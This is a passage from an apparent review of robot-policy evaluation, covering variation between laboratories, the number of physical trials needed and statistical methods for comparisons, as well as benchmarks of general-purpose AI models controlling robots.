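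### Why laboratories get different results

The same policy can get very different scores on what is supposed to be the same task. Yakefu and colleagues say that, in their experience, a success rate can go from 0% to 100%, or the reverse, with the same objects and model. They studied one cause, the person running the test, by having three kinds of testers run two tasks.

The testers who had collected the training demonstrations tried to place the objects as they had during training, and their results were fairly consistent. People who had only read the instructions got less stable results because they didn't know how much the positions were supposed to vary. The models' own developers, who were free to improve the success rate as much as they could, got the best scores. After seeing where the robot succeeded, they kept placing the objects in those spots, in a way that looked random.

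RoboChallenge no longer lets the tester choose the starting position of the objects. The software lays a picture of the required position over the live camera image, and the tester moves the objects until the two match. Yakefu and colleagues found this more consistent than relying on experienced testers. But because everybody faces the same few starting positions, developers could tune a policy to them, although Yakefu and colleagues haven't seen this happen.

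RoboArena addresses the same problem by hiding the policies' names from evaluators. An evaluator can still choose a favourable spot, but can't know which policy it will favour. This protects the ranking of the policies, but not their scores. On a day when the light is bad or the gripper slips, both policies may do worse, but the better one should still usually win.

Hardware can change the results within a single day. Zhou and colleagues ran the same policy on the same drawer task nine consecutive times, with 50 trials each. For the first seven rounds, the success rate stayed within about ten percentage points. After roughly eight hours, it began to fall, which they attribute to overheating motors. Their stations now pause for 20 minutes every six hours. If one laboratory tests in the morning and another at the end of a long day, such a decline could be mistaken for a difference between policies.

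Evidence is mixed on how much lighting and camera position affect a policy's performance. Yakefu and colleagues leave small changes in both uncontrolled because they think a good policy should cope with them. When they altered the images from one typical run, the policies' proposed movements hardly changed. But RoboArena's evaluators saw π0-FAST-DROID, one of the strongest policies, do worse in dim light.

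In the real-robot trials of *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation*, changes in lighting and image quality affected performance much less than moved or unfamiliar objects did. The ranking of the five policies also depended on the kind of change. GR00T N1.7 came first when the researchers altered the images but fourth when they reworded the instructions. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because each task had only five trials.

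These results suggest that a tester's choice of objects and positions matters more than the lighting. They don't show whether camera position matters, because the altered images changed the light, colour, contrast or sharpness but not the view. They also don't cover wear. Rubbing changes a surface's friction, as in Yu and colleagues' pushing experiments, so a benchmark's objects may slowly become easier or harder to handle.

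None of these experiments measures the effect of worn grippers or poor calibration, and none runs one policy on one fixed task in several laboratories. Without such a study, nobody knows how large a difference between two laboratories' scores must be before it reflects the policies rather than the laboratories. For now, comparing policies run in the same laboratory is safer than comparing published success rates.

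### Whether any task requires a new solution

The 2022 survey said that benchmarks for creative problem solving existed only in simulation. Under its definition, a task tests creativity only if the robot can't reach the goal with the methods it already has. The shared benchmarks rarely meet this condition:

| Benchmark | Same for everyone | Free to vary | Closest task to improvisation |
|---|---|---|---|
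| YCB objects | Objects | Robot, scene and often the task | Depends on the laboratory |
| NIST task boards | Parts and goal | Robot and software | None |
| FurnitureBench | Robot, parts, layout, demonstrations | Policy | None |
| DARPA finals | Course and time limit | Robot and operators | An unannounced task |
| AutoEval | Robot, scene, scoring | Policy | None |
| RoboChallenge | Robots, starting positions, demonstrations | Policy | Sweeping with a broom |
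| RoboArena | Type of robot, comparison procedure | Task, scene, evaluator | Hitting a robot with a marker |

RoboChallenge includes several tools, but the instructions name them and the demonstrations show how to use them. If a policy fails to sweep up the rubbish, the cause is poor control of the broom, because the policy didn't have to work out that it should use one. All six policies tested on AutoEval had been trained on a dataset with similar tasks.

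RoboArena comes closer to testing physical problem-solving because nobody fixes its tasks in advance. One evaluator asked for a robot, presumably a toy, to be hit with a marker, an unusual use for one. However, the instruction already stated the solution, and π0-FAST-DROID picked up the robot instead. More generally, Atreya and colleagues found that the policies were much better at moving objects directly than at using tools for tasks such as wiping or scooping, where they often froze.

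An evaluator could already set up the cup problem on a RoboArena robot, with the cup fixed to the table and a long spoon beside it, but would learn little at current success rates. If one policy solved such problems 4% of the time and another 2%, as in RoboWits, both would fail in about 94% of comparisons. A success would also be hard to interpret, because developers can enter a policy without disclosing its training data, which might include hundreds of demonstrations of scooping.

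DARPA's surprise task, which predates the survey, is the clearest example of a shared physical test that teams couldn't rehearse exactly. But each run included only one such task, which required an ordinary skill such as plugging something in, and people could work out what the robot should do. RoboWits tests physical problem-solving, but only its developers have tried it on a real robot, using three of its problems.

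The survey's statement therefore still holds for creative problem solving, though it is no longer true of robot benchmarks in general. Laboratories can share robots, hide the policies' names and automate much of the scoring, but they still have no shared set of physical problems from several domains in which the practised method is known to fail.

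## How many physical trials a conclusion needs

Even a carefully controlled physical test can rank two policies in the wrong order by chance. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers typically run each policy only 10 to 60 times on a robot. That is enough to detect a very large difference, but not a moderate one.

### The margin around a success rate

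If a policy's true success rate is $p$ and researchers run $n$ independent trials, the rate they observe will vary around $p$ with a standard error of

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A policy's observed success rate falls within 1.96 standard errors of its true rate about 95% of the time. With 20 trials and a success rate of 50%, the standard error is 0.112, so the margin is about 22 percentage points. A policy that succeeds in 10 of 20 trials could therefore have a true rate anywhere from about 28% to 72%. Halving the margin takes four times as many trials.

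The formula is unreliable when the observed success rate is near 0% or 100%. If a policy fails every trial, the formula gives a margin of zero, which is clearly wrong. A better approach is to find the highest true success rate at which 20 failures in a row would still be plausible. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of 20 failures is $(1-p)^{20}$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is 0.139. A policy with no successes in 20 trials could therefore still have a true rate of about 14%, by a one-sided 95% bound. This matters for improvisation, because policies solved only 2% to 4% of the RoboWits pivots. At a true rate of 4%, researchers would need 74 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

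The Wilson interval, a more elaborate formula, works at any success rate. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) lists its values for ten trials, including these:

| Successes in ten trials | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 28% |
| 3 | 11% to 60% |
| 5 | 24% to 76% |
| 8 | 49% to 94% |
| 10 | 72% to 100% |

On RoboChallenge's code-scanning task, π0.5 succeeded in five of ten trials and π0 in three. With so few trials, π0 could easily be the better policy on this task. The averages over all 30 tasks are much more reliable. *RoboLab* (2026), which also uses ten trials per task, treats its single-task results as rough indications and recommends at least 100 trials for firmer ones.

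### What a comparison costs

A comparison needs more trials than a single success rate because both rates are uncertain. Researchers conventionally accept a 5% chance of declaring a difference where none exists and a 20% chance of missing a real one. With true success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of trials for each policy is then roughly

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

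For rates of 50% and 60%, this is 7.85 × 0.49 / 0.01, or 385 trials. The next table assumes five minutes per trial, including the reset:

| True success rates | Trials per policy | Robot-hours for both policies |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 80% | 36 | 6 |
| 50% and 70% | 91 | 15 |
| 50% and 60% | 385 | 64 |
| 50% and 55% | 1,562 | 260 |
| 2% and 4% | about 1,140 | 190 |

*Physical AI* gives a similar figure, 356 trials per policy, for telling a 60% success rate from 70%. Comparing more policies requires more trials of each. Seven policies form 21 pairs, and if the researchers divide the 5% risk of a false alarm equally among the pairs, each policy needs about 740 trials instead of 385.

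Snyder and colleagues compared two VLAs, Octo and OpenVLA, on putting a carrot on a plate. In 100 trials each, Octo succeeded 68% of the time and OpenVLA 76%, but their statistical test could not establish which was better. They calculated that if those were the true rates, they would have needed about 500 trials of each.

### Blind trials and matched starting positions

More trials don't help if the comparison is unfair. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) describe three of the researchers watching a robot pour ice into a sink and then tip the cup over while setting it down. Two counted this as a failure and one as a success. The paper recommends writing down exactly what counts as success before the trials begin, and having someone who didn't write the criteria judge the results.

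The starting position can affect a robot's success more than the choice of policy does. Kress-Gazit and colleagues ran two shirt-folding policies five times from each of five starting positions, and the policies succeeded 72% and 80% of the time. Both always succeeded from three of the positions and mostly failed from another. If one policy had been given more of the easy positions, it would have looked much better. Kress-Gazit and colleagues therefore advise running both policies from the same positions, alternating between them in one session, and not telling the evaluator which policy is running.

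Keeping the same positions also helps reveal changes in the laboratory. One shirt-folding policy had succeeded in 13 of 20 trials from four of the positions. After someone reorganised the laboratory, it failed in all eight trials from those positions.

Matching trials by position can also reduce the number needed. If two policies tend to succeed and fail from the same positions, part of the random variation cancels out when researchers subtract one result from the other. With a correlation of $c$ between the policies' results, the number of trials falls to about $1-c$ times the original. A correlation of 0.5 would cut 385 trials per policy to 193.

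The analysis has to use the pairs to get this benefit. *SuperSuit* (2026) does so with McNemar's test, which counts only the scenes where one policy succeeds and the other fails, to check whether one policy wins clearly more of them. If two policies are equally good and their results differ in eight scenes, the chance that one of them wins all eight is 1 in 128.

*SuperSuit* also warns that its success rates are biased upward, because it tested three saved versions of each policy, each with 20 trials per task, and reported the best one. If all three versions had a true success rate of 50%, the best would score about 60% on average.

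The Toyota Research Institute applied many of these practices in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025). Large behaviour models are policies trained on many tasks, here more than 500. The researchers tested whether fine-tuning such a model for a task worked better than training a policy on that task alone. They grouped the physical trials by starting scene. Every policy ran once from each scene, in random order, and the evaluator didn't know which policy was running. Before each run, the evaluator lined up the objects with an image overlay, as RoboChallenge's testers do.

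The results cover 1,800 physical trials, with 50 for each combination of policy, task and test condition. Other staff rechecked about a quarter of the recorded trials and disagreed with the original judgement of success in 2.3% of them. The fine-tuned models were clearly better across all tasks combined. Results for single tasks were less certain, because when one policy succeeds half the time, 50 trials per policy are enough to reliably detect only gaps of about 26 percentage points or more. The researchers warn that many robotics papers may be "measuring statistical noise" because they use too few trials.

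In their own study, the researchers tested only one trained policy per method, because repeating the training and the tests would have been very expensive. Training involves chance, so the same method can produce a better or worse policy each time. More trials of those same policies would not measure this variation.

### Stopping early

A fixed number of trials is wasteful when one policy turns out to be far better than another. But if evaluators check the results repeatedly and stop at the first significant difference, they will report too many false differences. With five evenly spaced checks, each at the 5% level, the chance of reporting a false difference rises to about 14%. Adding trials after an inconclusive result and repeating the test causes the same problem.

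Snyder and colleagues' method, STEP, allows a check after every pair of trials while keeping the total risk at 5%. The evaluator first sets a maximum, such as 50 trials per policy. STEP spreads the risk evenly over them, allowing another 0.1 percentage points after each pair. It then calculates which scores after each pair would be unlikely enough between equally good policies to justify stopping. It does this before the first trial, so during the test the evaluator only has to look up the current score.

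| Comparison | Success rates | Trials available per policy | STEP stopped after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold a towel: less and more training (real) | 56% and 92% | 50 | 19 |
| Clean up a spill: unfamiliar and familiar objects (real) | 28% and 80% | 50 | 8 |
| Put a carrot on a plate: Octo and OpenVLA (real) | 68% and 76% | 100 | No decision |
| Put an eggplant in a basket: two versions of Octo (simulated) | 40% and 56% | 500 | 131 |
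| Stack cubes: two versions of Octo (simulated) | 0% and 3% | 500 | 225 |

The two simulated comparisons used a stricter risk of 1%. STEP saves the most trials when the difference between policies is obvious. In the cube task, where success rates were as low as in current improvisation tests, it still needed 225 trials per policy. At five minutes per trial, testing both policies on a real robot would take about 38 hours.

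### Scoring partial progress

Trials can also give more information if evaluators record how far the robot got. In one of Kress-Gazit and colleagues' tests, a two-armed robot had to pick up two spatulas, flip a pancake and put it on a plate. One policy succeeded in only 4 of 23 trials, but it picked up both spatulas and flipped the pancake every time. It usually failed to lift the pancake afterwards, so its developers can see which step to fix.

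Toyota's study shows how much progress scores can help. On five difficult tasks that the large model had not been trained on before fine-tuning, success rates showed a difference between the two methods on only two. Progress scores from the same trials showed a difference on four, although the test for progress scores controlled the risk of false positives less strictly.

Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, combine progress scores with early stopping. Their method, N-SCORE, works like a series of bets on the new policy. It starts with a stake of 1 and bets a fraction $\xi$ of the current stake on each pair of trials. If the new policy scores $r_1$ and the old one $r_0$, both between 0 and 1, the stake changes from $X_{n-1}$ to

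$$X_n = X_{n-1}\,\big[1+\xi_{n-1}(r_{1,n}-r_{0,n})\big]$$

If the new policy is no better, these bets can't make money on average, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. So the evaluator can stop and declare the new policy better as soon as the stake reaches 20. If $\xi$ were always 0.5 and the new policy always led by 0.6, that would take 12 pairs. In practice, the method adjusts the size of each bet using the earlier results.

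On existing records of more than 4,500 physical and 2,000 simulated trials, N-SCORE needed up to 70% fewer trials than tests that fix the number in advance, and up to 50% fewer than sequential tests that used only success or failure. The review *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) cites a difference that took 80 trials to establish when each was scored as success or failure, but 18 with a continuous score.

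Progress scores are harder to use for improvisation because the intermediate steps depend on the solution. In the cube-in-the-cup problem, a robot that floats the cube out with water would miss any points given for gripping the spoon. If touching the cup earned points, a robot would get them even if it only kept trying to lift the cup, which is fixed to the table. Testers would have to choose steps that every good solution shares, and there may be none before the cube leaves the cup.

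### Adding simulated trials

Simulated trials cost little, but their average may be wrong. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, correct it with a small number of physical trials. They run a policy in $n$ real scenes and in simulated copies of the same scenes, then simulate $N$ more scenes. With $Y$ for a real score and $f$ for a simulated one, their estimate of the real success rate is

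$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i-f_i)$$

The first term is the average score in simulation, and the second is the average difference between real and simulated scores. In one experiment, the policy averaged 0.174 in the additional simulations. In the paired scenes it averaged 0.246 in reality and 0.188 in simulation, a difference of 0.058, so the corrected estimate is 0.174 + 0.058 = 0.232. These scores include partial credit.

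The estimate is right on average even if the simulator is poor, provided that both sets of scenes are random samples of the same kind. Its precision depends on the simulator. The two terms come from separate scenes, so their variances add up. If $\sigma_Y$ and $\sigma_f$ are the standard deviations of the real and simulated scores, and $\rho$ is the correlation between them in the paired scenes, then

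$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\mu)=\frac{\sigma_f^2}{N}+\frac{\sigma_Y^2+\sigma_f^2-2\rho\,\sigma_Y\sigma_f}{n}$$

Physical trials alone give a variance of $\sigma_Y^2/n$. With unlimited simulation, the first term disappears. If real and simulated scores vary equally, the second term is $2(1-\rho)\sigma_Y^2/n$, so adding simulation reduces the variance only if the correlation $\rho$ is above 0.5, and increases it if $\rho$ is lower.

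Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, avoid this by multiplying all the simulated scores by a weight $\beta$. With unlimited simulation, the variance becomes

$$\frac{\sigma_Y^2-2\beta\rho\,\sigma_Y\sigma_f+\beta^2\sigma_f^2}{n}$$

This variance is smallest when $\beta=\rho\,\sigma_Y/\sigma_f$, where it equals $(1-\rho^2)\,\sigma_Y^2/n$. A correlation of 0.6 leaves 64% of the variance, so 64 paired trials are as precise as 100 physical trials alone. A correlation of 0.9 leaves 19%, and one of 0.3 leaves 91%. These are best cases, because simulation is never unlimited and researchers have to estimate $\beta$ from their data.

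### Agreement trial by trial

Badithela and colleagues tested their unweighted method on picking up toy food and other small objects and putting them on a plate or in a box. Each experiment used 60 paired results:

| Policy and test | Correlation | Variance of real scores | Variance of real-minus-simulated differences | Physical trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy trained only on a tomato, many objects | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | Over 25% |
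| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | Over 20% |
| π0, three starting positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | None |

For the diffusion policy, the variance fell by nearly half, but the saving in physical trials was only about a quarter. This is because Badithela and colleagues wanted margins of error that remain valid with few trials, and these are wider than the ones simple formulas give.

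The two π0 experiments differ only in whether they include the fourth starting position, which was difficult both in reality and in simulation. Without it, the correlation disappeared. The simulation results reflected the difficulty of that position but didn't predict which of the remaining trials would fail. There were also few failures left to predict, since π0's average real score was 0.98.

Their experiments don't quite meet the condition about similar scenes. The additional simulations used objects from a separate online collection because no large set of real objects with matching 3D models existed. The researchers removed objects unlike the real ones, but any remaining difference in difficulty would bias the estimate, and running more simulations would not correct that bias.

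A high correlation across policies doesn't guarantee that simulation will reduce the number of physical trials needed. Suppose policy A succeeds in 80% of scenes and policy B in 40%, both in simulation and in reality, and a policy's failure in a simulated scene doesn't predict its failure in the real one. The correlation across the two policies is perfect, but for either policy alone, the correlation between simulated and real trials is zero, so simulation saves no physical trials. SimFoundry's high correlations, for example, came from policies' average scores, not from matched trials.

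Similar average success rates in simulation and on real robots aren't enough either. Cui, Rayyan and colleagues (2026), in *Contact-Anchored Policies*, tested a policy that is given the point where it should touch an object. It picked up objects in 79% of trials with a real Franka arm and 80% in simulation, compared with 25% and 21% for π0.5. The real and simulated trials used different objects and scenes, so the results can't show whether the simulator predicts individual trials. *X4Val* (2026) uses unpaired data of this kind by training a neural network to predict real results from features of the scene, but how many physical trials this saves still depends on how well the predictions match the real results.

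For improvised tools, the correlation between individual simulated and real trials may well be low. A small difference in friction can determine whether a spoon slips while levering off a lid, and a simulator could get that difference wrong in one trial and right in the next.

### New problems as well as more trials

Repeating a few problems many times gives a precise score for those problems, but not for problem-solving in general. If a test has $m$ problems with $k$ trials of each, the variance of the average score is

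$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{m}+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{mk}$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ is the variation in difficulty between problems and $\sigma_w^2$ is the random variation between trials of one problem. More repeats reduce only the second term. Suppose a robot always solves half of all possible problems and never solves the rest. Twenty trials of each of ten problems make 200 trials, but the margin is still about 31 points, the same as for ten trials. With 200 different problems and one trial of each, it would be about 7 points.

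This applies to any benchmark, but creative tasks have a further difficulty. Once a robot has scooped the cube out of the cup and remembers how, the task no longer tests creativity, because a second success only shows that the robot can repeat a known solution. Its success rate may also rise during the test, but the formulas above assume that all trials are alike.

Testers can partly avoid this by restoring a saved copy of the robot's software before each trial, which isn't possible with a child or a crow. Repeated trials then measure how often that copy finds the solution. But the developers still know what happened in earlier trials. If they add scooping to the next version's training, the cup task no longer tests discovery, even if the robot has never seen the cup.

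Two policies can be tested on the same problems, since the problems are new to each of them. If their results have a correlation of 0.5, distinguishing a 50% success rate from 60% would take about 193 problems and 32 hours of robot time. If each problem took an hour to invent, build and check, preparation would take six times as long as the trials. RoboWits has 208 tasks, but they come from 30 originals, and a robot that remembers how it scooped the cube out in one version has already practised for the next. Distinguishing 2% from 4% could take more than 1,000 problems. After studying the failures, developers would need a new set of problems to test their next policies.

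## General-purpose AI models tested as robot controllers

Many of the policies described so far had to train on dozens of demonstrations before attempting a new task. General-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude, can attempt one given an instruction and a camera image. In autumn 2026 they overtook specialised robot policies on some benchmarks. However, most of their scores come from simulators, and testers have given them very different amounts of software, time and practice.

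### How a language model controls a robot

In the RoboTool experiments of 2023, GPT-4 planned from a written description of the objects and called ready-made skills. Newer models can work from camera images. Suppose a model has to get the cube out of the narrow cup. The control software sends it the instruction, the images and the current position of each joint. The model returns a target for the gripper, such as a point just above the spoon, or a short program that makes several movements. The software calculates the joint angles and moves the arm. It then sends new images, and perhaps the gripper's distance from its target. If the gripper missed the spoon, the model can try a slightly different position.

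The idea of using general-purpose AI models to control robots is several years old. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on MIT's website, lists *Code as Policies* (2023) and other early work. The idea attracted much more attention in September 2026, when an OpenAI employee had GPT-6 Astra paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm. Williams (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* that the painting took five iterations.

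机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) reports that, on a physical arm, Astra put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 trials but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20. The plan is almost the same for both tasks, so the difference probably comes from the precision the second requires.

### New tasks without demonstrations

Models that need no demonstrations make improvisation much easier to test. For the physical RoboWits trials, Lin and colleagues first had to collect 200 demonstrations per task. With a general-purpose model, a tester can fix the cup to the table, put a spoon beside it and start the first trial. The tester can also invent the problem long after the model's training ended. A failure is a little easier to interpret too, because the model isn't limited to the movements in a set of demonstrations.

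*Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents* (January 2026) examined whether general-purpose models could match systems with robot-specific training. Some now do better in simulation. On NVIDIA's RoboLab ranking, a language-model agent called AMP1 succeeded in 86.0% of 3,000 trials, compared with 49.2% for the highest-ranked vision-language-action (VLA) model. Language models also hold the top two places in an index that combines many robot benchmarks, according to Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026).

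General-purpose AI models are much less reliable on difficult physical tasks. On real robots in the RoboDojo-RC benchmark, the best language model finished only one in ten of the hardest tasks, at about 30 minutes and $115 per completed task. These figures seem to include failed attempts, since Playground projects that both would fall about tenfold from fewer failures alone. If so, a single attempt takes roughly three minutes and costs $11.50.

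It is unclear how much robot training these models have had. Anthropic reported that the progress of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, had not come from a concerted effort to improve its robotics. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra rates 382 points higher than its coding skill predicts, which on Playground's scale multiplies its odds of outscoring a rival by about nine. Playground believes that laboratories are fine-tuning the newest models for robot use, but says no one can yet identify the cause of the higher rating from public results. This matters for a test of improvisation because an outside tester can't tell whether a model has already practised the solution.

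### A simulated humanoid and physical arms

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a preview of a simulated benchmark, AA-Robotics-Sim. Each model controls a Unitree G1 humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The ten tasks fall into four groups:

| Group | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Reasoning | Play a given melody on a toy piano; give checkmate in one move; add a number on an abacus |
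| Picking and placing | Carry a box to a shelf; put a dish in a dishwasher; put laundry in a washing machine |
| Assembly and tools | Fit a part onto a cart; pour water through a coffee dripper; water plants |
| Mobility | Walk to a goal without moving a package |

The model first practises each task in five episodes, each in a new scene, and keeps only the notes and code it wrote. It is then scored in ten scenes with different rooms, lighting and details, such as a different melody. Every scored episode starts from a fresh copy of the saved files. Full success earns 100 points, and partial progress earns partial credit.

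| Model | Score | Successes in 100 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 71.0 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 57.5 | 43 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 53.7 | 41 |

Astra succeeded in all 40 episodes of the piano, abacus, cart and walking tasks, but in only 21 of the 60 episodes of the other six tasks. All the models together put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and none put any laundry in the washing machine. Cloth is hard to simulate, so the laundry result may partly reflect the simulator.

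The benchmark does little to test improvisation. The chess task requires reasoning only about chess. The plant task involves a tool, but the model doesn't have to choose it because the instruction mentions the kettle.

In October, Artificial Analysis had published a preview of AA-Robotics, a physical benchmark in which models controlled robot arms in its laboratory. The difference between its scores and the November ones does not measure the reality gap, because the two benchmarks pose different problems. A humanoid, unlike an arm on a bench, has to walk, look around and coordinate two hands. The models also changed, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out only on 17 November. Measuring the gap would require a paired experiment with the same models, tasks, robot and amount of practice.

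### RoboColiseum

RoboColiseum, a simulated platform with 78 tasks, opened on 14 August 2026. It appears to have no connection with RoboColosseum, the planned network of physical robots. In October, RoboColiseum published a comparison of four general-purpose models, which 机器之心's *对决RoboColiseum！GPT、Claude、Gemini机器人能力PK，险胜之后还有黑马* (2026) describes. The models received the same instructions and starting positions and chose the robot's next action. A program called Agent2Act checked each action, carried it out and returned the result.

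| System | Type | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Paimon | Robot policy | 77.54 |
| HiDream-O1-Embodied | Robot policy | 76.92 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | General-purpose | 76.28 |
| GPT-6 Astra | General-purpose | 75.99 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | General-purpose | 70.91 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | General-purpose | 66.86 |

The general-purpose models and the robot policies differ greatly in their abilities, which the overall scores do not show. Opus, Astra and Sol beat every listed robot policy at following instructions and at spatial understanding. In general manipulation, which includes opening doors and pouring, the four models scored between 39 and 47, and the robot policies scored between 63 and 66.

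The models also performed worse when their camera images were degraded. When the testers dropped frames, covered part of the lens and added noise, Opus's instruction-following score fell by about 20 points and Sol's by about 77, from 95.5 to 18. Changes in lighting and image quality had barely affected the five VLAs in the real-robot trials described earlier, but those trials tested other policies and probably used milder changes. A model that depends heavily on clean images could still do much worse on a real robot than in a simulator.

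All the ranked results come from simulation. The researchers separately tried Astra on a physical ARX Lift2 robot, where it picked up, placed and stacked blocks, though slowly. Its attempts to fold a towel failed until the researchers also gave it depth measurements from the cameras. They had changed some of the instructions too, so the depth data may not fully explain the success. A longer task, folding clothes in several stages, failed after the robot gripped a corner. These trials show that the control method works on a real robot, but they don't test the ranking, because they included only one of the four models.

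### Robots' Last Exam

Robots' Last Exam tests whole jobs, such as making a latte or scanning goods at a till. The model is told what to deliver and has to choose the materials, equipment and order of work. In the first round, nine models each attempted 16 simulated jobs once in each of two modes, according to 新浪科技's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026).

In one mode, each model moved two free-floating grippers and a camera, with no arms to get in the way. Claude Fable 5.2 completed five of the 16 jobs, Claude Opus 5.5 two and GPT-6.2 Astra one. In the other mode, the models attempted the same jobs with a simulated two-armed robot, the Astribot S1, and completed none.

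This comparison is unusually informative because only the body changed. At least some of the models could work out what to do but could not get the robot to do it. A reference program had already completed every job, so each has a solution, but it could read the simulator's internal state, which the models could not.

The ranking of the models is much less certain. If Fable and Astra were equally good, six successes would split five to one or more unevenly by chance about one time in five.

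Errors also build up over a job. Opus solved 39 of 80 separate steps when each began from a correct state, but in a full job it had to continue from whatever state its earlier steps had left. Failing to press the coffee firmly enough, for example, could spoil the drink several steps later. A five-step job in which each step succeeded half the time would succeed only about 3% of the time.

The researchers tested three short tasks on a physical two-armed ARX robot: pouring water, wiping a whiteboard and lifting a rubbish bag. GPT-6 Astra wrote a control program for the tasks, and the researchers debugged it in simulation, then ran the same frozen version in simulation and on the robot. The program called the model at certain points to locate objects. It succeeded in 85.6% of the real trials, and its success rate on each task was 8 to 13 percentage points lower than in simulation.

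The result is encouraging because few experiments that pair simulation with real robots have included liquids or soft objects. But it involved only one program, so it is evidence that a program can transfer from simulation to a real robot, not that simulation scores predict real-world performance. The researchers had also fixed the program's faults before the trials, whereas the models in the 16 jobs had to find and correct their own.

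### Packing car parts for Mercedes-Benz

Google DeepMind has reported a much higher success rate from a working factory. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, Parada (2026) introduced what she called the company's most capable vision-language-action (VLA) model. In a trial with Mercedes-Benz, the model controlled the arms and hands of Apptronik's humanoid robot Apollo 2, while a second model, Gemini Robotics ER, kept track of the overall job. The robot picked metal brackets out of bulk bins in the order the production line needed them and put them in the matching containers, succeeding 96% of the time.

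The trial took place at plants in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). The trial shows that a humanoid can do a useful job with real parts on a real production line, which no simulated score can establish.

The figure is hard to interpret precisely because Google DeepMind did not disclose the number of trials, their duration or the pace of the line. If the robot succeeded in 24 of 25 trials, its true success rate could be from about 80% to 99%. If it succeeded in 480 of 500, the range would be 94% to 97%. The figure's meaning also depends on what counts as a trial. If each bracket counts as one trial and a container needs five brackets, only about 82% of containers would have all five right.

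The robot had also had a few weeks of extra training, which Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said had greatly improved its performance. He said performance dropped only slightly on the real line, as 宋 (2026) reports in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*. This is good evidence that a robot can use a practised skill in a factory, but very little evidence that it can do a new task, especially since factories can arrange for parts to arrive in predictable places. Even among laboratory tasks, the same VLA's success rate on one task was a poor guide to its success on another. It closed a toolbox lid 93% of the time, took a mug off a hook and put it on a table 75% of the time, and swept rubbish into a dustpan 52% of the time, according to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026).

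### Software, time, practice and help

A general-purpose model can't move a robot by itself, so its score depends partly on the software around it. Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, tested Astra on a physical two-armed robot. When Astra chose movements directly from camera images, it succeeded in 90% of trials on an object-selection test, compared with 30% for a classical control system. When it had to pick from a list of preset movements, it scored only 25% on an easier test. Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Claude plays robotics*, also gave models several kinds of control over each robot, because a model that can direct a robot in broad terms may not be able to command its motors.

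The information that the software returns also affects performance. Astra solved nine of ten simulated RoboColiseum tasks with the full system, and eight without a report of how far each movement had missed its target. A difference of one task means little, but the average number of decisions rose from 17 to 36, and the average time from 32 to 58 minutes, according to 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*. Without a record of its earlier actions, Astra sometimes picked up a block and then kept repeating the same failed attempt to place it.

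Long delays are harmless if nothing moves while the model works out its next command, as in a paused simulator or with a block resting on a real table. They become a problem when water is running or a robot is losing its balance. 机器之心 reports that Astra was too slow to control a four-legged robot's walk directly at 50 commands per second, and the attempt lasted five seconds. Response time may also have contributed to Gemini 4 Argon's last place among the four models in the RoboColiseum ranking. It ran at a medium reasoning setting because its high setting was too slow for large-scale testing, while the other three ran at a high setting.

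After five practice episodes in AA-Robotics-Sim, a model may have saved a working method, so the ten scored scenes mostly test whether it can adapt that method to a new room. This is a sensible way to test a household robot, which will do the same chores many times. The first practice episode, before the model has any notes, would be a better test of improvisation. Robots' Last Exam comes closer to testing improvisation because each model starts from scratch and has one run.

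A single hint can give away the solution. In one unranked RoboColiseum trial, Astra gripped a cooking pot awkwardly and failed to lift it. After the researchers told it how to grasp the pot, it held the handles with both hands and lifted it. The trial shows that Astra could carry out the right grasp, but not that it could find that grasp without help. Operators who give this kind of help during a test need to report it or count the trial as a failure. The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026) suggests also measuring how long a robot can work before someone has to intervene. For the Mercedes-Benz trial, that could matter as much as the 96% figure, because a robot that needs help every 25 brackets still needs a person nearby.

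## Why a physical test that covers many domains is hard to design

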